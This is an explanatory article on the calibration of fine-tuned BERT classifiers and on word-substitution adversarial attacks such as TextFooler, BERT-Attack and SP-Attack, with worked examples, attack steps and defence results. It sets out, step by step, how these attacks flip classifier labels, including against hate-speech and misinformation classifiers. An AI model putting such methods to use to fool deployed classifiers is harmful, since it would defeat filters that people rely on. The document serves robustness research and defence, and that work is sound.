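# Changing BERT classifiers to be less confident when wrong, and the effect on adversarial attacks

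## Confidence, errors and word-substitution attacks on BERT

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network for processing text that Google researchers introduced in 2018. Engineers train it once on a large body of unlabelled text, then use labelled examples to adapt it to a task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or which section a news story belongs in. The classifier returns a label and a probability for that label. It is very accurate on ordinary text but easy to fool. Replacing a few words in a favourable review with near-synonyms can make the classifier label it unfavourable, often with a high probability, even though most readers would still call it favourable.

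Researchers call such an altered text an adversarial example. They have proposed changes to BERT's output layer, training objective, weights and attention, hoping to make it err less often, or at least less confidently. Judging these proposals takes care because a good score under attack can have several different causes.

### From a sentence to a probability

BERT splits a text into words and word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special marker in front of them. The base version runs them through 12 layers, each of which recomputes a vector of 768 numbers for every piece, using all the other pieces to its left and right. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used the marker's final vector as a summary of the whole text. To make a classifier, they added a matrix of weights with one row per class. Multiplying the summary vector by this matrix gives each class a raw score,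 called its logit. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also adds a constant to each score.) The matrix is the only new part of the network, but further training on labelled examples, known as fine-tuning, adjusts all of the network's weights, about 110 million in total.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

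Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to one. Suppose a review gets a logit of 2.0 for "favourable" and −1.0 for "unfavourable". Then $e^{2}$ is 7.39, $e^{-1}$ is 0.37, and the probability of "favourable" is 7.39 / 7.76, or 0.953. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 12 and 9 would give the same probabilities.

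Confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to the class it predicts, 95.3% in this case. In a two-class task, it is at least 50% because the classifier predicts the more probable class.

Fine-tuning tends to raise confidence. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, never quite reaches zero. In the example it is 0.049, and doubling the gap between the logits from 3 to 6 cuts it to about 0.0025 without changing any label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) described this effect in networks older than BERT in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They explained that a network that already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can still lower the loss by raising its confidence, and that larger networks have more capacity to do so, but they said they could not claim causality.

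### Confidence and calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. The standard summary of how far a classifier misses this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

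$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Ten invented predictions are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Confidence of each prediction | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 | 0.96 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 0.78, 0.75, 0.72 | 0.75 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| 0.58, 0.52 | 0.55 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

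The weighted sum is 0.080 + 0.025 + 0.010 = 0.115, an error of 11.5 percentage points. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so this classifier is overconfident.

A classifier with a low ECE can still make very confident mistakes. If it makes 100 predictions at 99% confidence and gets one wrong, it is perfectly calibrated, but it made that mistake with 99% confidence. A classifier that reports 90% confidence for every prediction and is right 90% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for high-confidence errors in classifiers already calibrated on validation data, so that poor calibration could not explain any errors found.

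*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) reports early measurements for BERT, fine-tuned on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, spotting paraphrases, and choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene. On test data from the same source as the training data, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.5, 2.7 and 2.5 points. On data from a different source, it rose to 7.0, 8.5 and 12.6. Dividing all logits by a single fitted temperature, which changes confidence but not the predicted class, reduced the same-source errors to around 1 point. It did not reduce the largest different-source error, which was 12.8 points after scaling. That error was on HellaSWAG, a dataset whose examples exploit statistical biases in pre-trained models, and BERT chose correctly among its four options only 34% of the time. HellaSWAG is the closest the study comes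 to testing an attack, as it did not include word substitutions.

Later summaries disagree about what Desai and Durrett showed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites their paper for the view that fine-tuned BERT is well calibrated. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) lists it among those that found BERT-style models poorly calibrated and often overconfident. Both readings have numerical support, and which one applies depends mostly on how closely the test data resemble the training data.

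Later work is more critical of fine-tuning. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports that pre-trained models are well calibrated at their original task of guessing hidden words, and that they become overconfident because fine-tuning overwrites what they had learned. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) found that models don't learn to become calibrated as they train. They varied six factors, including dataset difficulty, number of training steps and model size. They also found that calibration methods that involve learning did better, significantly reducing confidence in wrong predictions, which is closer to what a defender wants than a lower ECE.

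The effect of model size is less clear. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Dan and Roth as showing that smaller models give more reliable predictions, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites work by Xiao and colleagues in which larger models did better. Dan and Roth found smaller models more reliable only on familiar data and larger models more reliable on unfamiliar data, which may partly explain the disagreement. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that encoders, the family BERT belongs to, have an ECE of roughly 4.6 to 5.8 points on familiar data and 5.7 to 6.5 on unfamiliar data. The tasks and number of bins differ from those used in 2020, so the figures do not form a trend.

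### How a word-substitution attack works

The best-known attack on BERT classifiers is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* as a baseline. The attacker cannot see inside the network but can submit any text and read the predicted class and its probabilities, which makes this a score-based attack.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class drops. Rank the words by that drop, with a bonus for any deletion that flips the label by itself, and then strike out function words such as "the".
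2. Take the top-ranked word and collect up to 50 near-synonyms from a set of word vectors. Keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the sentence, and drop it if a separate sentence encoder puts the new sentence too far in meaning from the old one.
4. If any surviving candidate flips the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct class's probability most, and return to step 2 with the next word.

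For example, an imaginary classifier calls the review "A charming and gently funny film" favourable with probability 0.96. Without "charming" the probability is 0.71, without "funny" 0.84, without "film" 0.94 and without "gently" 0.95, so TextFooler starts by replacing "charming". It tries "delightful" (0.97), "pretty" (0.90) and "quaint" (0.66). None of these brings the probability below 0.50, so the attack keeps "quaint", which lowers it most, and moves on to "funny". With "quaint" in place, "amusing" gives 0.58, "comical" 0.44 and "laughable" 0.21. The last two both flip the label, and TextFooler picks "comical" because it changes the meaning less. The classifier calls the result, "A quaint and gently comical film", unfavourable with 56% confidence. The attack took 13 queries.

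The attack in this example used the classifier's probabilities at every step. If the classifier had returned only labels, there would have been no basis for starting with "charming" or keeping "quaint". The attack stopped at an error with just over 50% confidence, although "laughable" would have produced one at 79%, because TextFooler looks for errors regardless of their confidence.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the same loop but gets its replacement words from a different source. It ranks words by how much the correct class's logit drops when each one is masked, rather than deleted. It then uses a second BERT, which has not been fine-tuned, to predict words that fit at that position. The original word stays visible to this model, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. For sentiment tasks, the method also filters out antonyms,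 which BERT does not reliably separate from synonyms. The attack returns the first candidate that flips the label. The version in OpenAttack, a public toolkit of text attacks, uses probabilities instead of logits and stops if changing about a fifth of the words has not flipped the label.

Li and colleagues ran both attacks against fine-tuned BERT classifiers, on 1,000 test texts per dataset.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before attack | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Words changed (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) | Queries per text (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) |
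|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 95.6% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 12.8% / 4.1% | 743 / 273 |
| IMDB reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 6.1% / 4.4% | 1,134 / 454 |
| AG News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 22.0% / 15.4% | 357 / 213 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 15.5% | 11.7% / 1.1% | 4,403 / 1,558 |

These attacks mostly change several words. On AG News, 15.4% of 43 words is six or seven changes per text. Even on one-sentence film reviews averaging 20 words, where Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, TextFooler changed about three words per review. The overall attack success rate (successful attacks divided by the texts the classifier originally got right) is therefore of little use for judging single-word attacks without ASR1, which counts only the successes that needed one change.

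A serious objection to all these numbers is that the attacks may change what the text means. An adversarial example is supposed to keep its meaning, and "quaint and gently comical" is arguably fainter praise than "charming and gently funny". In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge the individual word substitutions made by four attacks on BERT. Combining those judgments with a probabilistic analysis, they concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. Jin and colleagues had reported the opposite, but their judges rated whole sentences, which is probably more forgiving than judging single words and may explain some of the difference. If Hauser and colleagues are even partly right, some of the "errors" in the table are reasonable answers to texts whose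 meaning has changed, and low confidence would be a better response to those texts than high confidence in the old label.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

A defender might want the classifier to make fewer errors under attack. They might also want it to be less confident when it is wrong, so that a person can check the doubtful cases or the system can decline to answer. A third possible aim is to give the attacker less information to search with. Papers often shift between these aims, but a classifier can meet any one of them and fail the other two. For example, suppose four classifiers all label the same 100 texts correctly before an attack.

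| Classifier | Texts for which some adversarial example exists | Texts for which the attack finds one | Mean confidence on those errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90 | 80 | 88% |
| Fewer errors | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Lower confidence on errors | 90 | 80 | 60% |
| Less information for the attacker | 90 | 30 | 88% |

The "fewer errors" classifier is more robust in the plain sense, and it is as sure of itself as ever when it fails.

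A defender can lower a classifier's confidence on its errors without changing the attack. Suppose the defender adds a final step that lowers a probability of 0.88 to 0.60, leaves 0.96 about where it was, treats both classes alike and never reverses the order of two probabilities. In a two-class task, TextFooler only compares probabilities with one another, so it will rank the words in the same order, keep the same substitutes and arrive at the same altered text. The only difference is that the classifier is less confident in the resulting error.

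The bottom row of the table is misleading because the attack succeeds less often even though all 90 adversarial examples still exist and a better search could find them. The defender might publish only the predicted class, which forces the attacker into a hard-label attack, or might push the probabilities so close to 100% that rounding removes the differences between them.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this last case with a real network. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on short film reviews, then made a second version by changing only the temperature. Both versions give the same label to every text, so every adversarial example for one is an adversarial example for the other. Accuracy under TextFooler nevertheless rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. Mean confidence on attacked texts also rose, from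 86.0% to 99.95%, although the aim is to make errors less confident. The "illusion" in the title is this kind of gain, which comes from disrupting the attack's search.

They also made a version with the temperature set very high. Its confidence fell to almost exactly 50% on attacked texts, but also to 50% on ordinary reviews, and its accuracy under TextFooler barely changed, at 21.0%. The aim should therefore be to lower confidence on errors relative to confidence on correct predictions. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) similarly criticizes ordinary temperature scaling for making correct predictions underconfident.

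### Why calibration does not carry over to attacked text

There is no reason to expect a classifier with a low ECE on its test set to give sensible confidences under attack, because calibration describes a classifier together with a particular distribution of texts. Guo and colleagues define it over one joint distribution of inputs and labels, and their methods for improving it assume that training, validation and test data all come from that distribution. An attacker searches the neighbourhood of each text for a version that the classifier gets wrong and submits it, so the submitted texts are not samples from that distribution.

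At its normal temperature, the DeBERTa model of Raina and colleagues was 89.0% accurate on ordinary reviews with a mean confidence of 97.1%, so it was overconfident by about 8 points. Under PWWS, another word-substitution attack, its accuracy was 20.4% and its mean confidence 86.0%. If both averages cover the same attacked texts, it was overconfident by about 66 points, and its ECE was at least that large, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

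Rescaling a classifier's probabilities cannot close the gap between its confidence and its accuracy on attacked texts. Confidence in a two-class task is at least 50%, so a classifier that is right on 20% of attacked texts will be at least 30 points overconfident on them. On the successful adversarial examples alone, accuracy is zero by definition, so the gap is at least 50 points. A classifier can still be noticeably less confident on these examples than on ordinary text, and the unmodified DeBERTa is already 11 points less confident. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips would tend to produce such a difference by itself, but an attacker who wanted a confident error could keep substituting words.

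Good calibration may even go together with reliance on a few telling words, which attacks exploit. A classifier that relies on such words can be right, and rightly confident, as long as nobody changes them. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for these "shortcuts" in five models on eight tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if a word that weighed heavily in it was also among the words most strongly associated with that label in the dataset. Models with a lower ECE tended to rely on shortcuts more. BERT on AG News had an ECE of only 0.01, and 97% of its predictions involved a shortcut. On the same dataset, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a different fine-tuned BERT from 94.2% to 12.5%.

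The pattern is a correlation, and some of the underlying figures look odd. Bihani and Rayz report an ECE of 0.44 for BERT on SST-2, a two-class sentiment task, alongside an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) in the low nineties. A model that accurate could only have an ECE that high if its confidence were near 50% on reviews it gets right, which is not how fine-tuned BERT usually behaves. The AG News result does not depend on that figure.

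## Measuring single-word and multi-word attacks

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test texts right. An attacker goes to work on those 900 and fools it on 720, changing one word in 180 cases and two or more in the other 540. There are three common ways to turn this into a rate:

- The attack success rate (ASR) is 720 / 900, or 80%.
- ASR1, with only the one-word successes, is 180 / 900, or 20%.
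- Post-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right: 180 / 1,000, or 18%.

Two formulas connect them:

$$\text{post-attack accuracy} = \text{accuracy before} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

$$\text{ASR1} = \text{ASR} \times \text{share of successes with one changed word}$$

Here they give 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 and 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. The first formula makes it easy to compare papers that report different measures. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) reports that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 91.54% to 6.59%. The ASR is therefore 1 − 6.59 / 91.54, or 92.8%, as the paper also reports. Its "performance drop rate" is the same quantity for a single attack.

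The second formula requires the number of words changed in each successful attack, which most defence papers don't report. Wang and Lin don't report it either, so readers can't calculate ASR1 from their tables.

### Why a multi-word attack undercounts one-word errors

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports single-word successes separately. Against BERT on AG News, TextFooler had an attack success rate (ASR) of 65.2%, and 17.0% of its successes changed only one word. Multiplying the two gives 11.1%, the same as the paper's figure for ASR1, its single-word success rate. The paper describes ASR1 both as the result of forcing an attack to change only one word and as a count of the one-word successes in its ordinary results. The 11.1% figure is consistent with the second description.

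An ASR1 of this kind measures how often a multi-word attack succeeded after changing one word. It is a lower bound, possibly a very loose one, on the share of texts for which changing one word can fool the classifier. When TextFooler moves on to a second word, it never tests changes to that word with the first one restored. In the example in the previous section, it replaced "charming" with "quaint" and then "funny" with "comical". If "A charming and gently laughable film" would have fooled the classifier, a one-word adversarial example existed, but the attack would still count as a two-word success.

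Forcing TextFooler to stop after one word would not fix this. It would still try only near-synonyms of the word it removes, and the most effective replacement may be unrelated to the original word. Xu and colleagues found that the same words recurred in adversarial examples from existing attacks, even when the texts were different. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly caused the classifier to mislabel business stories as technology stories. An attacker who knew such words in advance could skip most of the search.

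### Flip capability and ρ

Xu and colleagues measure how dangerous each word is by its single-word flip capability, κ (kappa). This is the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier can be made to get wrong by replacing one of their words with the given word. Their second measure, ρ (rho), describes the classifier as a whole and is the share of all text-word pairs in which the word cannot flip the text at any position.

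A made-up example with four reviews and a three-word vocabulary shows how they are related. A 1 means the word can flip the classifier's prediction for that review.

| | "never" | "dull" | "river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Review 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Review 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Review 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| κ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Six of the twelve cells contain a 0, so ρ is 0.50. The mean of the three κ values is also 0.50, and in general

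$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. Each κ is the average of one column. All columns have the same length, so the average of the κ values is the share of 1s in the whole table, and ρ is the rest.

But an attacker needs only one working word per text, and ρ doesn't measure how many texts have one. In the table, three of the four reviews do. If the six 1s were in only two rows, ρ would still be 0.50, but only half the reviews would be vulnerable.

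The measured values of ρ therefore look more reassuring than they should. Xu and colleagues tested BERT with every word at every position, using a vocabulary of about 20,000 words that left out punctuation and word fragments. This took 197 GPU hours on AG News and 115 on MR, a set of short film reviews. They got a ρ of 90.9% on AG News and 83.8% on MR, which means that about 1,800 words could each flip the average news text in at least one position, and over 3,000 could flip the average film review. On AG News, 95% of the words could each flip at least 6.5% of the texts, and on MR at least 12.4%.

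Neither measure accounts for whether the altered text is fluent or whether its original label still applies, so some of these flips are not errors. The most powerful words for film reviews were mostly negatives such as "never", and putting "never" into a favourable review can reverse its meaning. On AG News, seven of the ten most powerful words were about technology. "Linux" had a κ of 49%, and Xu and colleagues argue convincingly that one mention of Linux does not turn a sports report into technology news.

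### Estimating κ without trying everything

A 30-word text and 20,000 candidate words allow 600,000 different one-word changes. To avoid running the classifier on all of them, Xu and colleagues estimate the effect of each change from a gradient. They replace the word at position $k$ with BERT's mask token and run the classifier once forwards, to get the probability of the correct class $y$, and once backwards, to get the gradient. The gradient describes how the log-probability would respond to small movements of the mask's embedding, the vector that stands for a word at the network's input. For any word $w$, the estimate is

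$$u_w^{(k)} = \log f(y \mid s_k) + g_k \cdot (e_w - e_{\text{mask}})$$

Here $s_k$ is the masked text, $f(y \mid s_k)$ the probability of the correct class, $g_k$ the gradient, and $e_w$ and $e_{\text{mask}}$ the embeddings of the word $w$ and the mask. For example, suppose the vectors are two-dimensional, the masked text gets a probability of 0.80, whose logarithm is −0.22, and the gradient is (0.5, −1.0). If the embedding of "online" differs from the mask's by (−0.4, 1.2), the dot product is −0.2 − 1.2 = −1.4. The estimated log-probability is then −1.62, which is a probability of about 0.20. If the embedding of "river" differs from the mask's by (0.2, 0.1), the dot product is zero and the estimated probability stays at 0.80. "Online" is therefore worth testing first, because its estimated probability is lower.

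A 30-word text now takes 30 forward and backward passes, plus dot products that take little compute. The estimate treats the classifier as linear, which it isn't, so the method still has to test the promising changes on the classifier itself. It starts with the changes that have the lowest estimates and moves on after a fixed number of failures in a row, 512 by default. It then tries words that have already flipped many other texts of the same class, each at its most promising position, until it has failed another 512 times in a row.

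The method counts everything it leaves untested as a failure to flip, so any error makes the estimated κ too low and the estimated ρ too high. The error in ρ was small on the unmodified BERT. The estimates were 91.5% on AG News and 86.4% on film reviews, compared with exact values of 90.9% and 83.8%.

### An attack built for one word

SP-Attack (SP stands for single-word perturbation) takes the 50 words with the highest estimated κ and tries each one at every position in the target text. For a 32-word review, that gives 1,600 candidate texts. The attack tests them in random order until 50 have flipped the label or no candidates are left. It then picks one of the texts that flipped the label, using a score that rewards closeness in meaning to the original and penalizes awkward wording. For this and the other attacks, Xu and colleagues count a success only if a sentence encoder gives the original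 and altered texts a cosine similarity above 0.8.

They compared it with TextFooler and two other multi-word attacks, BAE and CLARE, which take their replacements from a masked language model much as BERT-Attack does. The results for an unmodified BERT were as follows.

| Attack | AG News: ASR | One-word share | ASR1 | Film reviews: ASR | One-word share | ASR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 11.1% | 72.4% | 49.2% | 35.6% |
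| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 6.9% | 41.3% | 66.6% | 27.5% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 32.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 93.5% | 100% | 93.5% |

TextFooler's ASR1 understates how vulnerable BERT is to single-word changes. On AG News, TextFooler broke about a ninth of the texts BERT gets right by changing one word, while SP-Attack broke more than four-fifths. Across four datasets and two classifiers (BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of it), SP-Attack had a success rate of at least 73%. In four of the eight cases, it beat the best multi-word attack, even though the multi-word attacks could change any number of words.

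The comparison was not quite even, because SP-Attack needs gradients to find its 50 words, while the other three attacks need only the classifier's outputs. Xu and colleagues imagine an insider who works out the list and leaks it. Preparing the attack also takes many queries. On film reviews, estimating κ took 12,242 queries per text, after which each attack took 470, compared with 1,460 for CLARE. If the attacker prepares on 1,000 texts, SP-Attack uses fewer queries in total than CLARE only after about 12,400 attacks. This may not matter to an insider with a private copy of the classifier, since nobody is monitoring those queries.

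Once the list is made, the attack checks only whether the label has changed and never uses the classifier's probabilities. Rescaling the classifier's confidence can stop TextFooler's search, but it would not affect this attack at this stage. It could, however, spoil the gradients used to make the list.

### Retraining on one-word changes

Xu and colleagues also propose a defence, SP-Defense, which keeps BERT's structure and continues its training on altered texts that keep their original labels. In half of each training batch, it replaces one word per text with the word estimated from gradients to be most harmful. For the other half, it chooses at random between the original texts, texts with a random word swapped in, and texts with a word swapped in that is much more common in another class. Retraining BERT this way took 1.4 hours on AG News, compared with 15 hours for A2T, a form of adversarial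 training they used for comparison.

SP-Defense is a useful comparison for the confidence-based methods because Xu and colleagues tested it against both single-word and multi-word attacks. It isn't designed to lower confidence, and they didn't measure confidence, so their results can't show how confident the retrained classifier is in its remaining errors. These are the results for BERT before and after retraining.

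| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | SP-Attack ASR | TextFooler ASR | TextFooler ASR1 | CLARE ASR | CLARE ASR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7 → 94.3 | 82.7 → 33.7 | 65.2 → 60.9 | 11.1 → 8.1 | 84.4 → 81.4 | 32.6 → 19.0 |
| Film reviews | 87.7 → 87.5 | 93.5 → 61.8 | 72.4 → 60.1 | 35.6 → 22.9 | 90.0 → 80.4 | 59.6 → 41.7 |
| SST-2 | 80.6 → 79.3 | 82.1 → 68.8 | 63.6 → 62.8 | 28.8 → 22.6 | 87.5 → 84.7 | 57.6 → 43.4 |
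| Hate speech | 94.5 → 93.7 | 92.1 → 64.4 | 57.2 → 55.8 | 33.9 → 14.4 | 83.6 → 75.6 | 49.0 → 25.2 |

SP-Attack's ASR fell by 30.4 percentage points on average, but results varied widely between datasets. On AG News, accuracy after SP-Attack rose from about 16% to 63%. On SST-2 it rose only from about 14% to 25%, and A2T did almost as well there, with an ASR of 69.5%. The SST-2 classifier was also weak before any attack, with an accuracy of 80.6%, while Wang and Lin's BERT reached 91.5% on the same task. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2025) report the same averages in *Single Word Change Is All You Need*, the journal version of the study.

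Multi-word attacks were much less affected. The conventional ASR fell in 20 of 24 comparisons (three attacks, four datasets, two classifiers), but the drops were often small. For BERT it fell in all twelve cases, by 4.8 points on average, but in half of them by less than 3. Each rate comes from 1,000 sampled texts, so its margin of error is up to about ±3 points.

Over the same twelve cases, ASR1 fell by 11.4 points on average. More than half of the lost one-word successes were therefore replaced by successes that changed two or more words. For CLARE on AG News, one-word successes dropped from 32.6% to 19.0% of the texts, while multi-word successes rose from 51.8% to 62.4%. When the defence blocked a one-word attack, changing more words usually succeeded. Reporting only ASR1 would make SP-Defense look far stronger against CLARE than it is, but reporting only ASR would hide most of the reduction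 in one-word successes.

All four exceptions to the fall in conventional ASR involved DistilBERT, and so did the worst result against SP-Attack. On film reviews, SP-Attack's success rate against DistilBERT went from 73.2% to 73.4% with SP-Defense, while CLARE's ASR1 fell from 63.9% to 40.2%. The 73.2% starting figure is strangely low. It is the lowest of the eight for undefended classifiers, and the rate was 92.2% after retraining with random word swaps. SP-Attack may have built a poor word list for the undefended DistilBERT, which would have made the baseline too low and hidden a real improvement.

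For RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, the results were more extreme in both directions. SP-Attack's ASR fell from 78.7% to 14.9% on AG News and rose from 68.1% to 70.8% on SST-2.

On film reviews, retraining raised BERT's ρ from 86.4% to 99.8% on training texts, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test texts, so much of the gain on training texts must come from familiarity with them. The retrained values are also estimates from the gradient search. Training a network against gradient-chosen changes may make its gradients a worse guide to the changes that still flip its classification. The search would then miss more flips than it did on the original BERT, making the retrained ρ look too high. Testing every word on a retrained classifier would show whether this happens, but would take another hundred GPU hours or more.

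ρ and ASR don't always move together, either. A2T cut SP-Attack's success on film reviews from 93.5% to 69.3%, while ρ on test texts got slightly worse, going from 77.2% to 76.2%. ρ gives every word in the vocabulary equal weight, however absurd the result, whereas SP-Attack concentrates on the 50 most dangerous and has to pass the similarity limit. For the question of what a one-word attacker can achieve, the ASR of an attack designed for the purpose is the better guide.

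### What counts as a success

The same attack on the same kind of classifier can have very different success rates in different papers. The table below shows results for TextFooler against a fine-tuned BERT, with missing figures calculated using the first formula above. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier benchmark of defences, is the source of one row.

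| Dataset | Study | Accuracy before | Post-attack accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT-Attack paper (2020) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% |
| AG News | Hauser and colleagues | 94.6% | 14.2% | 85.0% |
| AG News | Li and colleagues (2021) | 94.5% | 19.1% | 79.6% |
| AG News | Xu and colleagues | 93.7% | 32.6% | 65.2% |
| Film reviews | Jin and colleagues | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% |
| Film reviews | Wang and Lin | 85.6% | 3.9% | 95.4% |
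| Film reviews | Xu and colleagues | 87.7% | 24.2% | 72.4% |

The spread is over 20 points on both datasets, which is more than SP-Defense achieved against any multi-word attack. So only comparisons within a single study are very informative, and even those depend on the study's rules for the attacker.

Similarity limits have the largest effect on ASR. Hauser and colleagues reran three attacks on AG News, requiring each new word to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the word it replaced. TextFooler already has this rule. With the same classifier, ASR fell from 65.0% to 16.4% for PWWS, from 79.4% to 20.7% for BERT-Attack, and from 14.3% to 0.3% for BAE.

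A sentence-level similarity limit is a much weaker check than a word-level one, particularly for one-word attacks, because changing one word in a long text may barely change the encoder's representation of it. Of the four attacks Hauser and colleagues studied, BAE had the strictest sentence limit, a cosine similarity of 0.936, yet people rated its substitutions lowest. Xu and colleagues rely on a sentence limit of 0.8, and words like "Linux" are seldom near-synonyms of the words they replace, so SP-Attack's success rates could well drop under a word-level limit.

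Nearly identical limits can also differ in strictness. TextFooler's official limit is 0.841, but Hauser and colleagues point out that this refers to the angle between two sentence vectors and corresponds to a cosine of 0.878. The 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues describes its limit of 0.84 as a cosine, which would be looser.

That benchmark also limits how much of a text an attack may change, to 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB. Such percentages don't distinguish one-word attacks from multi-word ones. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports that successful attacks on long news articles changed 4.8% of the words on average. These articles average 314 words, so that is about 15 changes. In the paper's propaganda dataset, where texts average 22 words, 4.8% would be about one word.

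Their attack, an extended version of BeamAttack, tracks many partly altered texts at once, where TextFooler tracks only one. It can also delete words. Against BERT, it succeeded on 98% to 100% of texts in four of five misinformation tasks and on 80% in the fifth. Across all tasks and three types of classifier, it produced 6,503 successful examples. Fazla and colleagues analysed 2,130 that had a single substituted word and said these were 90.48% of all such cases, which puts the total at about 2,350. So roughly 36% of the successes changed one word, and with an overall success rate of 97.16%, ASR1 is about 35%. BeamAttack also used some words repeatedly, with "facts" appearing in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488. This is the behaviour SP-Attack exploits, and BeamAttack shows it even though it doesn't compute κ.

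Query limits matter because, as Li and colleagues (2021) remark, almost no model stays accurate under very large numbers of queries. They cap the attacker at 50 times the length of the text, which is about 2,200 queries for an average AG News story. SP-Attack has 50 words to try at each position, so it fits within that limit, but only if the queries spent on preparing the list of words don't count. Wang and Lin set no budget and use the default settings of TextAttack, a public toolkit. They attack every text in each test set and criticize the common practice of attacking a small sample. They also report the average number of queries and take a higher number to mean that a classifier is harder to attack, though it may only reflect a disrupted search.

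The measured success rate also depends on whether the attacker gets to respond to the defence. Suppose an attack finds 80 adversarial examples for the original classifier, and a modified one gets 60 of them right. The success rate seems to have dropped by three-quarters, but a new search against the modified classifier might find 75 others. Hauser and colleagues' test of their own defence may have this problem. They first trained BERT on texts with similar words swapped in, which cut TextFooler's ASR on AG News from 85.0% to 52.4%. They then added a step that makes eight randomly altered copies of each incoming text and sums the logits, and the rate fell to 3.9%. They describe this step as reverting attacks, which suggests that they applied it to adversarial examples already found for the classifier without it. An attacker who searched against the complete system might do considerably better.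 Xu and colleagues appear to have avoided this problem, since they estimated ρ anew for each retrained classifier, which would have given SP-Attack a fresh word list.

The objection that the attacks change the meaning of the text is weaker for one-word attacks than for longer ones. Hauser and colleagues reached their figure of 96% to 99% by requiring every substitution in a text to be acceptable. If a share $q$ of substitutions is acceptable and they are independent, a text with $i$ changes passes with probability $q^i$. When people saw TextFooler's substitutions in context, they rated 24% of them above "somewhat agree" on whether the meaning survived. At that rate, a one-word attack would pass 24% of the time, a two-word attack 5.8%, and a three-word attack 1.4%. Xu and colleagues found that 17% of TextFooler's successes on AG News change one word. If the same share applies here, valid one-word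 attacks would make up 0.17 × 0.24, or about 4%, of all TextFooler's successes, which is roughly Hauser and colleagues' estimate for valid attacks of any length. The two studies used different settings, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that most valid examples change only one word.

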